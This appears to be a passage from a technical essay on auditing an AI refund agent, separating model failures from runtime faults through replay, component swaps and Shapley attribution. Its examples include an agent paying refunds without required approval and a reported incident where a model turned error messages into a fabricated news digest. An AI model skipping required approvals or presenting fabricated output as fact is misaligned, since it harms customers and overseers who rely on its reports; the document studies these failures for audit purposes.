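The circuit diagnosis would probably add little to the refund audit. The researchers established whether a fact had entered the store by looking for it there. An auditor who knows the wording of the approval rule can do the same, with far less effort than a circuit diagnosis takes. Circuits could be more useful to researchers trying to find out why a model keeps making bad updates, once the store's change log shows that it does.

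## Separating the model's failures from the runtime's, with a worked case

Suppose the auditor finds the whole refund rule in the context the model received just before the payment. Then either the model ignored the rule, or the runtime altered or lost something the model did.

A definition in *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of runtimes on medical tasks, shows where one ends and the other begins. A runtime consists of three procedures, C, U and T. If s_t is the state of the run at step t, including its history, files and remaining budget, then:

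- c_t = C(s_t): the runtime builds the context
- a_t ~ m(· | c_t): the model writes a response, with some randomness
- (o_t, s_t+1) ~ U(s_t, a_t): the runtime carries out the response, collects the result and updates the state

T determines when the run stops. Only the middle line describes what the model does. The auditor therefore needs the exact context c_t and response a_t before attributing any failure to the model.

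### Runtime faults that look like disobedience

The faults in this table are invented, but each could make a well-behaved model appear to have broken a rule, or let a badly behaved one do damage.

| Runtime fault | In the refund case | Record that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool missing | The runtime leaves out `request_approval`, so the model can't ask | The tool definitions sent with that model call |
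| Call dropped | The model asks for approval, but the request never reaches a manager | The model's original response, compared with the approval system's log |
| Call altered | The model writes a refund of 34.0 and the runtime sends 340 | The original response, compared with what the payment system received |
| Error hidden | The approval service is down, and the runtime returns "OK" | The service's own log, compared with the result in the context |
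| Permission too wide | The refund tool accepts any amount from the agent | The permissions in force at the time |
| Run stopped early | The runtime reaches its step limit before the agent can send a required receipt | The stop reason and the limits in force |

A permission that is too wide doesn't change what the model decides. It lets a wrong decision reach the bank.

Several of these faults arise where the runtime translates between text and tool calls. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of vLLM, a program for running open models. In automatic mode, vLLM extracts tool calls from the generated text with a parser that is often specific to one model. The same attempted call may count as valid under one configuration and fail under another. A provider's content filter, which runs outside the model, can also reject a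 request, and a test that looks only at the final answer will record the rejection as the model's failure.

An audit's terms can also hide the difference between the model's failures and the runtime's. Tatsat and Shater compare what a task requires, what the model signals internally and what the runtime does. They define a missed tool call as one that the task requires but the runtime doesn't make. A dropped approval request would fit that definition even though the model had issued it. The auditor should instead use two labels, "model didn't issue the request" and "runtime didn't deliver the request".

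### Eight weeks of silent failures

Real runtimes produce such faults. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 incidents between April and June 2026 in a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs. In each one, the system was failing while all its automatic indicators stayed green. These silent failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days.

| Class | Incidents | Mechanism |
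|---|---|---|
| Environment | 1 | The code works in development but not on the production computer |
| Wrong assumption | 4 | The code expects a file location or format that doesn't occur in practice |
| Swallowed or diluted error | 5 | A layer discards the error or removes its cause |
| Fabrication | 4 | Error text or other unsuitable material becomes plausible false output |
| Omitted step or blind diagnosis | 8 | Nobody completed a deployment step, or the diagnostic tool itself was blocked |

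In one case, a backup provider's free quota ran out. The provider's response included the reason, but three layers of software each removed part of it, and the operator saw only "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". If an error from the shop's approval service lost detail in the same way, the model might receive a message too vague to act on.

The fabrications are the hardest to tell from a model's own mistakes. In one, a malformed character made a request fail, and a logging function wrote the error messages into the data for the next step. The model at that step wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the assistant sent to its user as a routine digest. An auditor who saw only the digest would probably have called it a hallucination. In another, the call to the model failed and a simple text filter produced a weekly review from leftover headings, but the status file recorded that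 a language model had written it.

Wu attributes the fabrications to the system because the system supplied polluted context. This is convincing for the review, which no model wrote. It is less certain for the invented crisis, because a better model might have reported that its input consisted of error messages. Wu didn't give the same input to another model, so the study can't separate the model's contribution from the system's.

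Wu also divides most incidents into a trigger, an amplifier that spreads the fault and a concealer that hides it. In the invented crisis, the malformed character was the trigger, and the misdirected error messages were the amplifier. Fixing only the trigger would have left the system vulnerable to other malformed inputs.

People who read the assistant's output found about 70% of the silent failures, although the system had 4,286 automated tests. The study left out failures that tests caught early, which exaggerates this contrast. The frequencies may also not apply elsewhere, since they come from one system whose owner classified the incidents with Claude, without independent coders. Claude had also helped build the system and write the paper.

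### Swapping one component at a time

Teams often have a language model read a failed transcript and identify the cause. The prompt in *Co-Harness* (2026) has the model choose among six root causes, including a faulty tool definition, memory overflow and an error by the agent. This is quick and can suggest where to look. But Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) that labeling a finished transcript can't distinguish a cause from something that merely occurred in the same run. They want researchers to restore the state before the failure, change one thing, and let the agent continue.

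An auditor has four such tests:

| Test | Stays the same | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the run | Everything | How much the outcome varies by chance |
| Same context, another runtime | Model and exact text | A fault in how the runtime carries out calls or stops |
| Same runtime, another model | Memory, tools and initial text | The choice of model matters |
| Same task, complete change of runtime | Model and task | Something in the runtime matters, possibly the context it builds |

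The repeats are essential because agents often recover without any repair. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, tested corrections to 62 failed runs in the simulated back office of an online shop. As a control, they restored each run to a random step, replayed the agent's own action and let it continue. It succeeded in 27.7% of these continuations. They therefore score a correction a′ at step t against a placebo, which is the original action a_t replayed at the same step:

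effect = (success rate after a′) − (success rate after a_t)

Each rate comes from five continuations. Grok 4.7 did best of the 13 models. Its corrections had an average effect of 51.3 percentage points, but its lead over the others was not statistically significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons.

Changing the text at a single decision gives a cleaner comparison than repeating a whole task, because whole runs can diverge later for unrelated reasons. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) keeps everything before the decision fixed and changes only the context that the model sees there. The state of the environment has to be consistent with the changed text. If the auditor adds the refund rule after the original payment has gone through, she is testing a situation that a compliant agent wouldn't have been in, so she should start the test before the payment.

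The restored state must also match the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp checked this in 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, using a fixed procedure in place of a model. Restored copies with the same random seed matched one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the live run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots didn't include the position in the sequence of random numbers, and every copy matched the live run once they did. The final grade never changed, so comparing grades would not have revealed the problem. An auditor should compare a restored run with the original log, not just with other restored runs.

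Published comparisons show that the runtime can affect scores greatly. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports GPT-5 scores ranging from 33.9% with one runtime to 49.6% with another. Those figures come from public leaderboard entries, so other settings may have differed too. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) controlled these settings on long programming tasks. Changing the model within a runtime moved scores by only 2.5 to 5 points, and in six of nine comparisons, changing the runtime reversed which of two models scored higher. Models with such close scores can easily switch order, partly by chance.

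Other studies reach different conclusions about whether the model or the runtime matters more. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites one analysis in which scores varied more between models than between runtimes, and another in which weaker models were more sensitive to the runtime. The shop needs to test its own combination of model and runtime rather than rely on a benchmark.

### Failures that a reminder can repair

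Some failures are hard to assign to either the model or the runtime. *FIRE* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) studied agents that reached a working solution and then lost it. In one task, an agent wrote a server, confirmed that it responded, and then finished. The server shut down with the agent's session, so the test found nothing running.

They call a failed run a procedural loss if it meets three conditions:

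1. There is evidence that the agent can do the task, such as a successful second attempt.
2. The runtime can observe a warning state before the failure.
3. A limited intervention by the runtime could change what happens next without supplying the solution.

They then wrote runtime rules for these states. Most rules add a short instruction, such as telling the agent to restart the server in a separate session and check it again. Two rules refuse a tool call. To find out whether the content of a rule mattered, or only the interruption, they compared five conditions on 14 tasks, with two attempts each, using a mid-priced version of GPT-5.6:

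| Condition | Attempts passed | Intended behaviour appeared |
|---|---|---|
| No added rule | 11 of 28 | 11 of 24 |
| Specific rules | 17 of 28 | 22 of 24 |
| Generic review text at the same moments | 10 of 28 | 13 of 24 |
| General instruction to verify | 11 of 28 | 14 of 24 |
| Request to reconsider | 12 of 28 | 12 of 24 |

The specific rules beat the generic text by 25 percentage points, with an interval from 7 to 46 and a p-value of 0.061. They affected the agent's behaviour more clearly than its success. For example, one rule made the agent compare a program's output with a reference, but both attempts still failed because the agent couldn't write the program.

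On 87 tasks, rules raised the share that the agent solved in both attempts for all three versions of GPT-5.6. The share rose from 50.6% to 54.0% for one version, from 55.2% to 60.9% for another and from 64.4% to 73.6% for the third. The gains in average success were not statistically significant for any single version. Agarwal and Jain founded the company that develops the runtime software used in the experiment. They identified the models by the provider's names, so they couldn't confirm that the weights stayed the same.

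If a reminder repairs a failure, that doesn't prove the runtime caused it. The model chose to finish while the server still depended on its session. The definition of a procedural loss is useful for finding where the runtime can help, but the auditor needs the model's context and response to determine which component went wrong.

### Fifty refunds per condition

We can now work through the refund case with invented figures. The auditor copies the shop's systems and restores the copy to the moment before the customer's message. She runs the same $340 refund request 50 times in each of three conditions, with a simulated manager who always approves when asked. A run complies if an approval is recorded before the money moves. Every other run ends in an unapproved payment.

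The manager originally wrote "refunds above $200 need a manager's approval", but memory stored "large refunds need approval". The search often returns notes on deliveries instead. The three conditions follow the replacement ladder for memory:

| Condition | Compliant runs | 95% interval | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| As deployed | 12 of 50 (24%) | 14% to 37% | |
| Perfect retrieval of the stored entry | 34 of 50 (68%) | 54% to 79% | 22 runs |
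| Rule in its original wording | 43 of 50 (86%) | 74% to 93% | 9 runs |

Seven failures remain in the last condition, where the model had the complete rule. For each one, the auditor compares the model's original response with the approval system's log. In two runs, the model asked for approval, but the runtime dropped the request after a timeout and returned "approved", so the model paid. In the other five, the approval tool was available, but the model called the refund tool without asking, and the runtime executed the call unchanged.

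| Component | Failures out of 38 | Share | 95% interval, in runs out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 22 | 58% | 12 to 29 |
| Storage | 9 | 24% | 1 to 17 |
| Runtime | 2 | 5% | 1 to 7 |
| Model | 5 | 13% | 2 to 11 |

The intervals use Wilson's method for single rates and Newcombe's for differences, and both treat the runs as independent. The intervals are wide enough to affect the shop's priorities. Retrieval accounts for 13 more failures than storage, but the interval for that difference runs from about −2 to 28, so 50 runs don't quite establish that retrieval is the bigger problem. More runs of this request would narrow the interval, but the shop would need to test other amounts and other customers to learn about refunds in general.

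The 22 and the 9 are differences between separate sets of runs, so the auditor can't identify 22 particular runs that failed because of retrieval. The 2 and the 5 are individual runs with their own records. Checking those records is much more efficient here than doing another swap, because repairing the runtime would be expected to raise compliance only from 43 to 45 runs, and the auditor would need about 1,000 runs per condition to detect such a small change reliably.

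She can still replace the model and keep the runtime and context the same. If another model asks for approval in all 50 runs, that suggests the original model caused the failures, although the difference from its 45 out of 50 falls slightly short of conventional significance (p = 0.056). If several models fail about as often, the rule's wording or its position in the context may have contributed to the five failures, and attributing them to the model alone would be too simple.

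The auditor can't tell from these rates what caused the customer's original refund, because it was a single event, and has to return to the log of that run. If the search returned only delivery notes then, the rule never reached the model, regardless of what happened in the staged runs.

### The order of the replacements

The auditor repaired retrieval first and the wording second. She could also have put the original wording into the store and left the faulty search in place. Suppose the agent then complies in 16 of 50 runs:

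| Order | Retrieval | Storage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval first | 34 − 12 = 22 | 43 − 34 = 9 | 31 |
| Wording first | 43 − 16 = 27 | 16 − 12 = 4 | 31 |
| Average | 24.5 | 6.5 | 31 |

The order of the repairs doesn't change the total, but storage accounts for 9 failures in one order and 4 in the other. Better wording helps little while the search keeps missing the entry. Neither order is wrong, since some failures need both repairs.

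The average in the last row is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and divides a joint result among its contributors. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses it to divide blame between the steps of a run. The paper tests it on a simulated failure that occurred only if two steps both went wrong. Changing one step at a time made each look fully responsible, so the blame added up to more than the whole. The Shapley values for the two steps were 0.44 and 0.45, and the value for a third, irrelevant step was almost zero. Shah validated the method only on simulations with known answers, but the arithmetic applies equally to components.

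The runtime's share also depends on the order of repairs, because the runtime can drop a request only if the model makes one. In the last condition, the runtime dropped 2 of the model's 45 requests. At the same rate, repairing the runtime in the deployed system would rescue about 0.5 runs in 50. The fault would show up more often once the shop had repaired its memory. An auditor should report the order she used, or the average across orders with the range.

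### A readout on the five model failures

If the shop runs an open model, the auditor can add a readout for the five runs in which the model had the rule but didn't ask for approval. Suppose she has a probe for "this refund needs approval", validated on other refunds, and it is positive just before the refund call in four of the five runs.

The result indicates that, in four runs, the activations contained information from which the probe could work out that approval was necessary. It doesn't show that the model knew this and broke the rule anyway, because the probe may have made a comparison that the model never made. If one direction in the activations represents the amount and another represents the limit, a linear probe can subtract one from the other and detect that $340 is more than $200.

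Even if it had, the result might not have affected the choice of tool. To find out, the auditor would have to run a causal test by changing the representation and letting the model continue. If the choice changed, that would show only that the representation can influence it. Further tests would be needed to tell whether the representation was too weak in the five failures or something else outweighed it.

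A simpler check is to run the probe on the 43 compliant runs. If it is positive in 39 of them, it is positive about as often when the agent complies (91%) as when it doesn't (80%), so the presence of the information can't explain why five runs failed. The auditor would also need to test the probe on refunds below $200 with the same rule in context, in case it only detects the text of the rule.

With only five runs, the 95% interval for four out of five is 38% to 96%. The readout can still suggest what to test next, either a reminder at the moment of payment if the result is positive or a clearer or more prominent rule if it is negative. It doesn't change the division of the 38 failures, which the auditor worked out without activations.

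### Cause, remedy and accountability

The shop could prevent all 38 unapproved payments by having the runtime check the approval system for a matching approval before the refund tool pays more than $200. The runtime would block the payment if there was none. This would work whether the search had missed the rule, memory had shortened it, the runtime had lost the request or the model had ignored the rule.

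The missing check did not cause the agent to skip the approval. It was missing in the 12 compliant runs as well, so it can't explain why the agent complied in some runs and not in others. Its absence did allow the payments to go through, and in that sense it contributed to the loss of money. An audit report therefore needs three separate findings:

| Finding | Question | Answer in the refund case |
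|---|---|---|
| Cause | Why was there no valid approval? | Retrieval 22, storage 9, runtime 2, model 5, in the order tested |
| Remedy | What would stop it from happening again? | A check before payment, then repairs to memory and the approval request |
| Accountability | Who had the duty and the power to prevent it? | Depends on contracts, roles and decisions |

Canale and Soulis point out that a correction can repair a run without addressing the earliest cause of the failure, so the most effective remedy may be far from the cause. The shop also shouldn't assume that the model that best explains its failed refunds would be the best at preventing them. GPT-6.1 Sol's corrections had an effect of 45.2 points when it knew that a run had failed and could read all of it, but 30.6 points when it had to supervise the same runs live and intervene before an irreversible action.

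A payment check also does not fix the agent's behaviour. In the deployed system, the check would refuse 38 of 50 refunds, and those customers would wait unless the agent then asked a manager. The agent might well ask. One rule in *FIRE* stopped an agent from opening a damaged database until it had made a full copy. The agent made the copy and passed in all four attempts, compared with three of four without the rule. The shop should test what its own agent does after a refusal, and should still repair the agent's memory.

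It should also test the check itself. Wu found 67 automatic checks that had passed for months without testing anything, because the program that ran them looked for their code in the wrong field and ran an empty string instead. His team now breaks each rule once to confirm that the check responds. In a review of 15 incidents, the existing checks could not have fully prevented any, but the ones added afterwards would block 13 from recurring. A new payment check therefore protects well against another unapproved refund but does little against a kind of failure nobody has thought of.

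Accountability depends partly on who controls the rules for memory. Zhu, Sun and colleagues argue that the runtime manages most agent memory because it selects what to keep, retrieve and show, while the model determines how to use the resulting context. They count memory as part of the runtime, but an audit can still examine memory separately. A fair comparison of models has to keep memory the same. When comparing complete agents, each agent's memory is part of the product, so memory mistakes count against the agent.

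The same boundary matters in a dispute over the refund. If a supplier sold the shop a complete agent, all 38 failures are in that product. If the shop bought access to a model and built the rest itself, only the five model failures concern the model's supplier, and the shop is responsible for the other 33. When a model writes or rewrites the memory, the auditor also has to ask who chose that arrangement and who set its limits.

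Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents with lasting memory, suggest properties to record for each stored item. Three of them are especially useful here:

- **Authority:** what allows this entry to influence an action? The shop's log should show who could set or change the refund limit.
- **Provenance:** where did the entry come from, and what changed it? This would reveal when "above $200" became "large".
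- **Recoverability:** can the shop find and undo the decisions that followed from a wrong entry? It may need to review every large refund since that change.

These records can show who made a decision, but not what that person should have done. Suppose an engineer warned before launch that the refund tool had no limit, and a director approved it anyway. The director may be accountable for all 38 payments, even though the division by cause attributes none of them to the missing check.

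### What changes with a closed model

The shop can do most of this investigation through an ordinary API. It controls the memory, context and tools, so it can run all three conditions and compare the model's responses with its own logs. It can also try another model in the same runtime. But an ordinary API doesn't expose the model's internals, so the shop can't get a readout on the five remaining failures or test whether a particular representation influenced them.

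The label "model" also becomes less precise. A provider may filter requests, add instructions or convert generated text into tool calls before the shop receives a response. The shop can't inspect those steps, so it should attribute the five failures to "the model or the provider's service". The model's original output may help narrow this down, if the provider can supply it.

Exact replay is also less likely. Shah notes that hosted models can respond differently to the same input, even at settings meant to remove randomness, because the provider processes requests in batches that vary. The auditor should therefore compare rates over many runs, running the conditions in random order on the same days.
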